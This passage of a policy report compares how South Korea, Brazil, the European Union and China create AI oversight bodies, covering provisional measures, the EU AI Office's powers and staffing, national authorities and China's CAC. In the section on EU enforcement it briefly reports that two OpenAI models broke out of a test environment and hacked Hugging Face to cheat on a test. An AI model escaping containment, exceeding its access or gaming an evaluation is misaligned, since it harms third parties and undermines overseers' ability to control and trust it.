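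The grace period is due to end in January 2027, but in December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it. The federation argued that the government had not settled the detailed standards (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). Seungmin Helen Lee proposes that the ministry instead phase in enforcement and raise the penalties. Hers is the better approach for the largest developers, which can afford lawyers and pose greater risks, but small firms have a fair case for more time.

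The minister who must decide is also responsible for building up the industry. The promotion to deputy prime minister strengthened both roles without favouring oversight over growth.

### Brazil's provisional measures

Brazil's constitution also requires a law to create or abolish a ministry. But when a matter is important and urgent, Article 62 lets the president adopt a provisional measure (*medida provisória*), which has the force of law at once. Congress then has 60 days, not counting recesses, to convert it into an ordinary law, and this period can be extended once by another 60 days. If Congress rejects the measure or misses the deadline, the earlier law applies again. Congress must therefore act for a Brazilian measure to last, whereas American reorganization plans usually took effect unless Congress blocked them.

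After 45 days, an undecided measure blocks most other business in whichever chamber is considering it. Until 2001, a measure lasted only 30 days, but presidents could reissue it repeatedly. A constitutional amendment that year banned them from reissuing a failed measure in the same annual session.

On 1 January 2023, the day he returned to the presidency, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva used a provisional measure to increase the number of ministries from 23 to 37. The new ministries included Brazil's first Ministry of Indigenous Peoples, and their ministers could start work at once. But Lula's own party held only about an eighth of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, and some parties with posts in his cabinet often voted against him.

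Congress approved the measure only hours before it would have lapsed. The Chamber passed it on 31 May by 337 votes to 125, and the Senate followed on 1 June. If it had lapsed, the old list of 23 ministries would have returned, and ministries that had been working for five months would have lost their legal basis.

Members representing farming interests used the deadline to change the measure. They moved responsibility for demarcating Indigenous land from the new ministry to the Justice Ministry. They also took the national water agency and the rural land registry, which helps officials detect illegal deforestation, away from the environment ministry. Lula kept his 37 ministries, but two of those he cared about most lost responsibilities.

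### How the data protection authority became an agency

The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) also began with a provisional measure. Congress tried to create an authority in the 2018 data protection law, but President Michel Temer vetoed that part because only the president may propose a law that creates an executive body. He then issued the provisional measure, which Congress converted into law in July 2019. The first directors took office in November 2020, and a further law made the authority more independent in 2022, according to *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho Junior, 2025), a presentation to the Chamber by the authority's head.

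On 17 September 2025 Lula signed a law to protect children online and a decree that gave the ANPD the job of enforcing it. The same day he issued *Medida Provisória nº 1.317* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), which turned the ANPD into a full regulatory agency. The measure changed "Authority" to "Agency" in its name and created a permanent career for specialist data protection regulators (Senado Federal, *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória*). A permanent career might matter more to an AI regulator than the change of status, because borrowed staff can return to their old departments.

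The Chamber approved the measure on 9 February 2026 and the Senate on 24 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Provisional Measure No. 1317 entered into force*. Particle.news' *Brazil's Chamber Approves Measure Making ANPD an Autonomous Regulator* gives the Chamber's vote as 271 to 127. The 120-day limit, which excludes the recess, ended on about 25 February, so Congress again acted just before the deadline.

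The measure became law on 25 February as Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.352* (2026), three weeks before the children's law took effect. In March a presidential decree, Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 12.881* (2026), set out the agency's structure. The decree attaches the ANPD to the Justice Ministry but recognizes its autonomy over its decisions, administration and finances.

### What a majority changes in each country

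| Reorganization | President's support in the legislature | From proposal to final vote | Started work |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2013 | Bare majority | 51 days | After the vote |
| South Korea, 2025 | About three fifths, with allies | 11 days | After the vote |
| Brazil's ministries, 2023 | Unreliable coalition | 151 days | Before the vote |
| Brazil's ANPD, 2025–26 | Unreliable coalition | 160 days | Before the vote |

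Brazil's Congress took about three times as long over each measure as the South Korean Assembly took during its deadlock, but Brazil's new bodies operated throughout. A South Korean president's majority mostly affects how soon a reorganization can start. In Brazil, a reorganization starts immediately, and the president's support in Congress affects how much of it survives.

After an AI accident, the Brazilian order of events would be more useful because a new body could begin work that day. It is less suited to recruiting scarce specialists, who may hesitate to join an agency that could disappear within months. The South Korean order also forces a president to persuade opponents before reorganizing, although Lee had little need to.

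### The Brazilian AI bill

Brazil has been much slower to give the ANPD powers over AI. The Senate approved an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024. It would classify AI systems by their risk to people's lives and rights, with rules for each level, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). In the Senate's text, bodies such as the central bank would regulate AI in their own sectors, and the ANPD would coordinate the national system of regulators and supervise uses of AI that no other regulator covers. Fines could reach 50 million reais for each violation, hundreds of times the South Korean maximum.

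A senator proposed the bill, so it had the same problem that led Temer to use his veto in 2018. The government has since sent Congress a complementary bill that would create the system of regulators (Jornal Empresas e Negócios, 2026). Brazil can therefore create a permanent AI regulator only if the president proposes it and both chambers of Congress approve it.

The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025, and a special committee had held 12 public hearings on it by the end of September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote until he had a deal with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). He had good reason to seek one, because any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate, which can reject them.

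Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports, while the electoral court imposed its own strict rules on AI in the campaign. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Unlike an American bill, it will not expire when the new Congress meets in February 2027, because the Chamber keeps bills that come from the Senate.

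The ANPD can already act against AI companies that misuse personal data. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order the next month, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. This power would be little help against a model that is dangerous for other reasons, such as skill at cyberattacks.

A Brazilian president could fill this gap temporarily with a provisional measure that let the ANPD inspect advanced models or suspend their use. Few other elected leaders could create such powers over private companies in a day. Congress would still have to approve the measure within about four months, not counting recess, and what happened to Lula's ministries suggests that it would ask for something in return.

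## The European Union: the AI Office and the national authorities

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can create an oversight office within itself by its own decision, as it did with the AI Office in January 2024. Creating a separate agency requires a regulation, which the Commission proposes and both the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must approve. The AI Office supervises the companies that build general-purpose models. National authorities in the 27 member states are responsible for most other AI systems, but most states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities.

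### An office that came before its law

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Forty-seven days later, the European Commission adopted the Office's founding document, *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the AI Act did. The Commission said it acted quickly because it needed to start preparing for the act "as soon as possible".

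Neither Parliament nor the member states voted on the Commission decision that created the AI Office. The decision placed the Office in DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and filled its official posts with people who already worked there. An existing fund, the Digital Europe Programme, pays its running costs. The decision gave the Office tasks, such as developing tests for the largest models, but the power to make companies cooperate had to come from the AI Act.

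Parliament first wanted an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. During the negotiations it accepted a smaller version inside the Commission, according to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which draws on a report by the news outlet Euractiv.

The AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats references to the Office as references to the Commission. The Commission could therefore rename the Office, split it or move it to another department without losing any of its legal powers over AI companies. Reorganizing the Office could still break up the team that knows how to use those powers.

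### What a separate agency would have involved

The Union's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, took the other route at almost the same time.

| | AI Office | AMLA |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposed the legislation | April 2021 | July 2021 |
| Parliament and Council adopted it | June 2024 | May 2024 |
| Body began work | First half of 2024 | July 2025 |
| Direct powers over companies | August 2026 | 2028 |

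The Commission gained roughly a year of preparation by setting up the AI Office on its own. The Office took seven weeks from the political agreement, while AMLA opened four years after the Commission proposed it. Comparing those two periods overstates the time saved, because the law that gave the Office its powers took about as long to pass as AMLA's did. AMLA first needed a host city, and Frankfurt was chosen from nine candidates. It then needed a chair, a board and staff.

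A 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice would also have limited a separate agency's discretion. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that subsidized scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the payments they demanded. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use judges can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to choose between policy aims. Delegating that discretion would transfer responsibility to a body to which the treaties never gave it.

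Later judgments have applied the Meroni doctrine more generously. The United Kingdom challenged the power of the Union's securities markets agency to ban short selling, a way of betting on falling prices. The Court upheld the power in 2014 because the legislation set precise conditions for a ban. It relied on the doctrine again in 2024, in a case about a failed Spanish bank. It held that the plan for winding up the bank became binding only when the Commission endorsed it, so the Commission, not the agency that drew up the plan, was answerable for the decision.

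An AI agency could thus test models, demand documents and probably fine companies for clear breaches. The power to recall a model over a danger that experts dispute would be harder to delegate, because it requires weighing the danger against the economic loss. Parliament and the Council could write precise conditions for a recall, but these would soon be out of date because the technology changes so quickly. They could also leave the final decision to the Commission. Meroni is a reason to limit an AI agency's powers, but the Union could still create one.

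### Powers over the companies that build models

The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office's powers escalate. The Office can first demand technical documents and information about training data. If these are insufficient, or if the act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the company must give them access, including to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw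 or recall the model. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the act applies the 3% maximum to that too. No other government examined so far has comparable standing powers over frontier developers. South Korea's minister can suspend a service, but the fine for ignoring the order is trivial.

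An incident in July 2026 showed why the year without enforcement mattered. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. The act already required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Office could not yet penalize a company for failing to report one.

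The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, with additional questions for providers of models that pose systemic risks (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). When a journalist asked on 11 September about further incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" where necessary. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The threat is legally credible, but it is less certain that the Office has enough experts to defend a recall in court.

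### What the digital omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the political agreement to 7 May 2026 and the entry into force to 27 July. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The process took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act. Both institutions had reason to hurry because they wanted to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems that would otherwise have applied from 2 August.

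The omnibus left the Office's powers over models largely unchanged but widened its authority over finished products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including policing, the courts and much of finance.

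For the systems it supervises, the Office can now enter a company's premises in the Union, copy its records, question its staff and order access to a system. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses. It can impose the same maximum fines for prohibited uses of AI as the national authorities can.

These inspection powers apply only within the Union, but most leading developers train their models in the United States. An inspector could visit a European sales office and find little about how a model was trained. Demands for documents and for access to the model will usually be more useful than visits.

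The omnibus also requires the Union to give the Office "adequate resources", though "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The Office can cite that clause when it asks for staff, but the clause does not guarantee a budget or a number of posts.

### Staff and money

About half a year before the duties for model providers began, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, counted around 85 people in the AI Office, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act. He compared this with the more than 150 at Britain's AISI and called for over 200 people to implement the rules. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later put the Office's staff at more than 125, with plans to recruit another 35. It reported that the Office had hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds and attracted some leading researchers to its AI safety unit.

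By 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of Parliament that more than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan puts the number in the unit that evaluates models at 36. Either number measures oversight better than the total, which includes staff who do other work. For example, one of the six units the European Commission lists in the Office promotes excellence in AI and robotics.

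The AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people when enforcement began, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to around 110. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus has also given these teams more products to supervise.

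The Office's budget is harder to compare with AISI's. The founding decision assigns the Office no fixed sum, and its costs come out of both the department's staff budget and a programme that also funds other AI work. By contrast, an agency like AMLA has its own published budget, which Parliament can examine line by line, and it collects fees from the companies it supervises.

### Whether the Office is independent enough

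The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially but sets no such requirement for the AI Office, whose staff answer to a commissioner. The founding decision directs the Office to support "the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union", so its conflict of interest resembles that of the American centre in the Commerce Department. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies under supervision are based. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether trade talks had delayed an investigation.

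Defenders of the arrangement can argue that direct control gave the Office staff and powers sooner. They would be right about staff, since borrowed officials had begun work before the AI Act was in force. By August 2025 the Office had overseen a code of practice that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed.

The case for housing the AI Office in the Commission, instead of in a separate agency, is weaker when it comes to powers. The AI Act could have created an agency in June 2024. If it had followed the timetable of AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, it would have opened in mid-2025, a year before the Office could enforce anything. The Commission could have run a temporary office until then and handed over its work. The agency might still have needed the Commission's approval for a recall, because the Meroni doctrine limits the discretionary powers that EU agencies can hold.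 It would therefore have given critics more of the independence they wanted in testing and investigation than in the most serious decisions.

The present system has some safeguards. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and companies can challenge fines before the Court of Justice. The omnibus requires the Office to publish its main decisions on the systems it supervises, including any penalties, whereas the American centre stopped publishing its assessments because the administration told it to. These rules make it easier to detect a bad decision than a failure to investigate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

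### Twenty-seven countries with one deadline

The AI Act gave every member state the same task and deadline, which is rare in comparisons between countries. By 2 August 2025, each had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already in use or on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the organizations that certify products. Each also had to choose a single point of contact.

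*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that most states were behind schedule one week before the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the act, counted nine states with both kinds of authority on 17 June 2026. Another twelve had named one or proposed candidates, and six had named none. Three of the nine missed the deadline, since Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026, so at most six of the 27 states met it in full. Germany's law brought the total to ten at the end of July 2026, and others may have followed since. Poland's lower house, for example, had passed a bill in June.

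*Ready, Set, Regulate* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, listed seven single points of contact in September 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found eight on the Commission's list in March 2026. A government can send the Commission a contact before its parliament has passed a law. Luxembourg, for example, was on the September list, although its law was still a draft in June 2026.

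Denmark's case shows that even the better count is uncertain. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Danish act named three authorities and took effect on the day of the deadline. Yet the newspaper B.T. reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark still had no national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). The act may have covered the AI rules that applied in 2025 but not the transparency rules that began a year later.

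### Constitutional type explains almost nothing

Thirteen member states are parliamentary, thirteen are semi-presidential, and only Cyprus is presidential. The Future of Life Institute's results are very even across these types.

| System | Both authorities | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Semi-presidential | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Presidential | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The semi-presidential group includes countries like Ireland and Austria, whose presidents seldom use much power, but moving them to another group would not reveal a strong pattern. The need for a statute did not determine the outcome either. Hungary used a government decree and Ireland a ministerial order, while Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia passed acts.

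Population size fits the record better. Eight of the 15 states with fewer than 10 million people had named both authorities by June 2026, compared with only one of the 12 larger states, Italy. If size made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of small states would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because other dividing lines and other explanations could also have been tried.

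A state's size may only partly explain how quickly it named its authorities. Small states may have fewer regulators to coordinate, and Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner. But Ireland named its authorities in 2025 even though it divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, while Estonia, with about 1.4 million people and a reputation for digital government, had not named any.

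Elections and weak governments delayed some countries. Germany's coalition collapsed, France had no majority, and Belgian parties took almost eight months to form a government after the June 2024 election. But some countries with stable governments were also slow. Greece has a single-chamber parliament and a one-party majority, which should make legislation easy by Tsebelis's reasoning, but it was still waiting for a draft law in June 2026.

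Federal systems also did poorly. None of the Union's three federations, Austria, Belgium and Germany, had named both authorities by then, though with only three cases this would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time. An existing regulator helped less than one might expect. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the AI Act became law, but had not yet formally named a notifying authority.

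States did much better at a simpler task, which was to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities, by November 2024. All 27 had done so by June 2026. Most could list bodies they already had, whereas they had to give a market surveillance authority for AI new tasks and money, and often had to pass a law. Governments also risked little by being late. The Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice, but that usually takes years. The omnibus then postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the national authorities were late, according to its preamble.

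This record is good evidence against a simple link between constitutional type and speed within the Union, but poor evidence about the United States, South Korea or Brazil, because Cyprus is the only presidential system in the sample. EU law had also settled the hardest question in advance by setting the rules and most of the powers. A country that must still decide whether to regulate AI developers at all faces a much larger dispute, in which the number of veto players may matter more.

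Naming an authority is also only the first step towards oversight. In August 2026, the European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on states giving their authorities enough resources. Ireland, one of the quicker states, did not expect to open its national AI office, which would coordinate its authorities, until that month, a year after the deadline.

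## China: reorganization decided by the ruling party

In China the Communist Party decides how to reorganize the government, and the legislature then approves part of the decision. In 2023 the legislature voted only ten days after the Party adopted a plan. Yet the Party does not appear to have used this power to create a central AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, clears chatbots before companies offer them to the public. Several ministries share the remaining work, and none has clear responsibility for finding out whether an advanced model is dangerous.

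### How the Party reorganizes the state

The Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, adopts a single plan for Party bodies and state institutions. The part about the State Council, China's cabinet, then goes to the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), which meets in full every March. The NPC has never rejected such a plan.

Many changes do not even need this vote. According to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, the NPC must approve the creation, merger or abolition of the State Council's main departments, which are the ministries, the cabinet-level commissions, the central bank and the audit office. The Party and the State Council can rearrange lower-ranking agencies without it. The Party can also set up its own bodies to direct state agencies, or absorb an agency completely.

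A Party office then issues rules, known as *sanding* ("three determinations"), that set each affected body's functions, internal structure and authorized number of staff. The authorities do not publish all of these rules.

Some organizations have both a Party name and a state name. For example, the CAC, the country's main AI regulator, is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The Party can therefore reorganize it as it would any of its own offices.

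### The rounds of 2018 and 2023

China reorganized the State Council in 1982, in 1988 and every five years after that, so 2023 was the ninth round. The 2018 round created several ministries and, according to CSIS's *Publication of the Full Text of the Plan for Deepening the Reform*, moved considerable authority from the State Council to the Party. A translator's note in CSET's *CCP Central Committee Publishes Plan for Deepening the Reform* calls the final version much more modest than the original proposal and suggests that the leadership had found the original too ambitious. Agencies that stood to lose responsibilities may also have resisted it, but the public record does not show which explanation is right.

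The 2023 reorganization moved quickly once the Central Committee met. Xu (2023) reports in *Party plenum highlights institutional reform* that the meeting adopted the draft plan, and Xin (2023) counts 203 full and 170 alternate members in attendance.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26–28 February | Central Committee meets and adopts the draft plan |
| 7 March | NPC receives the State Council part |
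| 10 March | NPC approves it |
| 16 March | Authorities publish the full plan, including the Party part |
| 20 March | New State Council announces its structure |
| October | National Data Administration opens |

Xinhua's *China's State Council institution reform plan approved* (2023) confirms that the National People's Congress (NPC) had the plan for three days. The NPC approved the text unchanged. It voted before the authorities published the Party's half of the plan, although that half changed who directed some ministries.

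The most important change for technology was the creation of a new Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, to oversee national research strategy, major projects and the national laboratories. It replaced four older coordinating groups, according to CSET's translated *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*. The Ministry of Science and Technology became its administrative office.

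Accounts differ on whether this strengthened the ministry. NPC Observer, following the plan's wording, says the ministry gained a bigger role in organizing a national effort to achieve technological breakthroughs, while CSET says it was weakened. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the ministry now serves a more powerful body but handed other ministries some of its programmes, including work on high-tech industry.

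The State Council's half of the reorganization created the National Data Administration under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry. The new agency combined the NDRC's work on data policy with digital economy planning taken from the CAC, according to The China Project's *China’s new National Data Bureau*. It opened in October, more than seven months after the NPC's vote. It is meant to make more data available to businesses, including AI developers, and has no general role in checking whether AI models are safe.

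The plan also cut authorized staff at every central agency by 5% and set those posts aside for priority areas. Most democratic governments would find it hard to take posts from every department at once. Reallocating posts this way could be useful for staffing an AI office, but the plan did not specify which areas would receive them.

### Who oversees AI

The CAC has the most direct power over AI companies. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, date from July 2023, three months after the CAC published a draft. Developers of the large models behind public services must pass a security assessment, and the CAC's filing system is the main way to clear such a service, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. AISI and the American testing centre have no power to require such assessments or to clear services.

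But the assessment mainly concerns political content, so a model could pass it and still help someone plan a cyberattack. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, notes that the measures require companies to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

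Chinese agencies can also impose duties on companies without a new statute, because existing laws on cybersecurity and data give them broad authority to write rules. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, four months after publishing a draft. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version was softer overall but stricter on protecting children. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official's count of about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. This rulemaking power probably speeds up Chinese oversight more than the power to create agencies does.

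Other bodies have narrower roles:

| Body | Main role in AI |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| NDRC | Planning, investment and computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network security |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security risks |
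| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International negotiations |

Chinese agencies have overlapping responsibilities for AI. For example, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, points out that the industry ministry has set up a committee for AI standards although one already existed under the market regulator.

Chinese authorities recognize the more extreme risks. The national cybersecurity standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A third version followed a year later. But the framework is guidance and does not oblige developers to submit models for testing on these risks. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, says regulation of the most advanced models depends mainly on "the ethical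 conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### A safety association without its own laboratory

China's counterpart to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 at the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing universities and research centres that represents China abroad and advises the government. It relies on its members' staff, as France's INESIA does, but unlike INESIA it has no testing programme of its own. Several of its members do test models.

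The network took longer to form than one would expect in a system where one party makes the decisions. Chinese experts publicly discussed a national institute in June 2024. Over the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions and websites and tried to become the official institute. The network let the government avoid choosing among them. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found that the network had no secretariat or executive body, and inferred that the government had not yet decided on its approach to AI safety.

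Singer and colleagues think the association's leaders are credible when they claim government support, but could not establish its exact relationship with the state. They also found it hard to judge the quality of its members' tests, which range from checking for content that harms China's image to checking whether a model gives advice on making dangerous chemicals.

Asia Society concludes that in China, as in the United States, the experts have no authority and the agencies in charge don't know enough. China has more power than the United States to keep a service off the market, but the agency that holds this power specializes in controlling information.

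### New bodies in 2026

AI-specific reorganization has been mostly local. Wenzhou opened a municipal AI bureau in September 2025, and Zhuhai and the Haizhu district of Guangzhou followed in December, according to Xinhua (2025). In July 2026 the Shunde district of Foshan opened a bureau for embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, according to 科技日报's *人工智能局”相继挂牌，在下一盘什么棋？* (2026).

These bureaus mainly promote industry. *多地“人工智能局”挂牌，如何办成实事？* (申, 2026) explains that computing power, data, money and other resources are spread across departments for science, industry, planning, finance and data, so a company may have to approach each one. A single bureau can bring the departments together and match AI developers with factories that need their products. This helps a robotics company but adds little to the oversight of advanced models.

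The new national bodies also have other purposes. On 20 October the government set up China National Data Group, a state company that will develop data resources and support AI, according to *新央企“国家数据集团”成立* (陈, 2026). In July President Xi Jinping endorsed an intergovernmental AI organization based in Shanghai. *China moves to institutionalize its vision for global AI governance* (Hsiao, 2026) presents the organization as part of China's effort to shape international rules.

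Officials want more domestic oversight too. The NDRC promised in the summer to speed up work on an AI law and to build systems for monitoring risks, issuing warnings and responding to emergencies (央视新闻's *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026)). In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive risk control system to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Neither the NDRC nor Chen named a new agency to run these systems in those announcements.

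An AI law could create a dedicated AI regulator. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but that no official draft had appeared. A model law by scholars, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes such a regulator and licences for high-risk uses. The government has not said whether it will adopt the idea.

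### Whether a single decision-maker reorganizes fastest

By Tsebelis's reasoning, China should reorganize very quickly, because one disciplined party controls every institution that has to agree. The formal stages of the 2023 reorganization support this. No opposition party could delay the vote, no second chamber had to consider the plan, and no court was likely to suspend it.

But the ten days exclude the drafting, which took place in private, so outsiders cannot measure how long the whole process took. In China most of the bargaining happens before the government publishes its proposal, whereas in a democracy much of it happens afterward, so the public part of China's process looks faster.

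The five-year cycle can delay reorganization for years. The next regular round is due in 2028, and AI may have changed greatly by then. The leadership can act sooner in an emergency but does not always do so immediately. It opened a national disease control administration in May 2021, more than a year after COVID-19 broke out.

Ministries and senior officials have no formal veto, but they can slow a change. Asia Society describes China's AI governance as fragmented by design, because Xi has divided responsibility for it among several leaders. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, for instance, is formally responsible for the NDRC, while another vice premier, He Lifeng, retains influence there through officials he knows. A new AI regulator would take responsibilities from several of these leaders' organizations. Xi could overrule them, but only if he considered the question important enough to spend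 time on.

Companies can resist as well. The Party created the National Data Administration in a few months, but firms reportedly resisted its early attempts to inventory their data because they wanted to protect commercially valuable information.

Local governments take even longer to reorganize. The 2023 plan aimed to finish the central changes by the end of that year and the local ones by the end of 2024. It let provinces set up their science and technology bodies "according to local conditions", so the results were bound to vary. This flexibility lets a city try an arrangement before the central government does, as Wenzhou did with its AI bureau, but uneven implementation is a more serious problem for a safety rule that should apply everywhere.

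I think a system in which the ruling party decides can formally approve a reorganization fastest, but it is unproven that it can establish working oversight fastest. China has had the legal means to create a strong AI testing agency since well before 2023, and no legislature stood in the way. It has not done so, probably because of its leaders' priorities, especially economic growth and control of information, and rivalry among existing bodies.

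Outsiders also have difficulty telling how well the existing bodies work. In Britain, parliamentary committees and auditors examine reorganizations in public. China's audit office belongs to the State Council, the NPC seldom challenges ministers in public, and the press works under Party control. The CAC publishes lists of AI services it has cleared, but outsiders cannot tell from them how thoroughly it tested a model or whether a company received an exception. Even the structure is partly hidden. Asia Society mentions a reported leading group on semiconductors with an AI office inside the NDRC, and a ministry could have set up a similar unit for AI safety without announcing it.

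## How fast each system built AI oversight

Governments with very different constitutions have set up AI testing offices within days or months. They have taken much longer to gain legal powers over AI companies, and many still have none. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada are among the governments without these powers, although their prime ministers can rearrange departments without asking parliament first.

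### Four intervals

A government can create a public body long before that body is fully working. Officials reportedly created Britain's energy and climate department in a single night, according to an LSE blog post, and the teams behind such changes often had to start with little or no staff, buildings or equipment. A prime minister can announce a department on a Friday and expect it to exist on Monday, but it "will not be running at full capacity for months, if not years", according to a 2019 Institute for Government report quoted in The Independent.

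Four separate dates help show how fast each system built AI oversight: when a body was established in law, when it first published work or supplied work that someone used, when it had a settled staff and budget, and when anyone gained enforcement powers over AI companies.

For the United Kingdom, the count starts in April 2023, when Rishi Sunak announced the £100 million taskforce. He turned it into the AI Safety Institute in early November, a little over six months later. The institute tested unreleased models with its American counterpart in late 2024, so its first work came at most 19 months after the announcement. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the Spending Review of June 2025 set aside £240 million for the institute, which had then waited 26 months for a settled budget. DSIT's research plans put this at £60 million a year until 2029–30, slightly less than the £66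 million planned for 2025–26. The institute still has no enforcement powers after 43 months.

The other rows follow the same method, in months up to early December 2026.

| System | Start of count | Legal existence | First work | Settled staff and budget | Enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | 6 | At most 19 | 26 | None after 43 |
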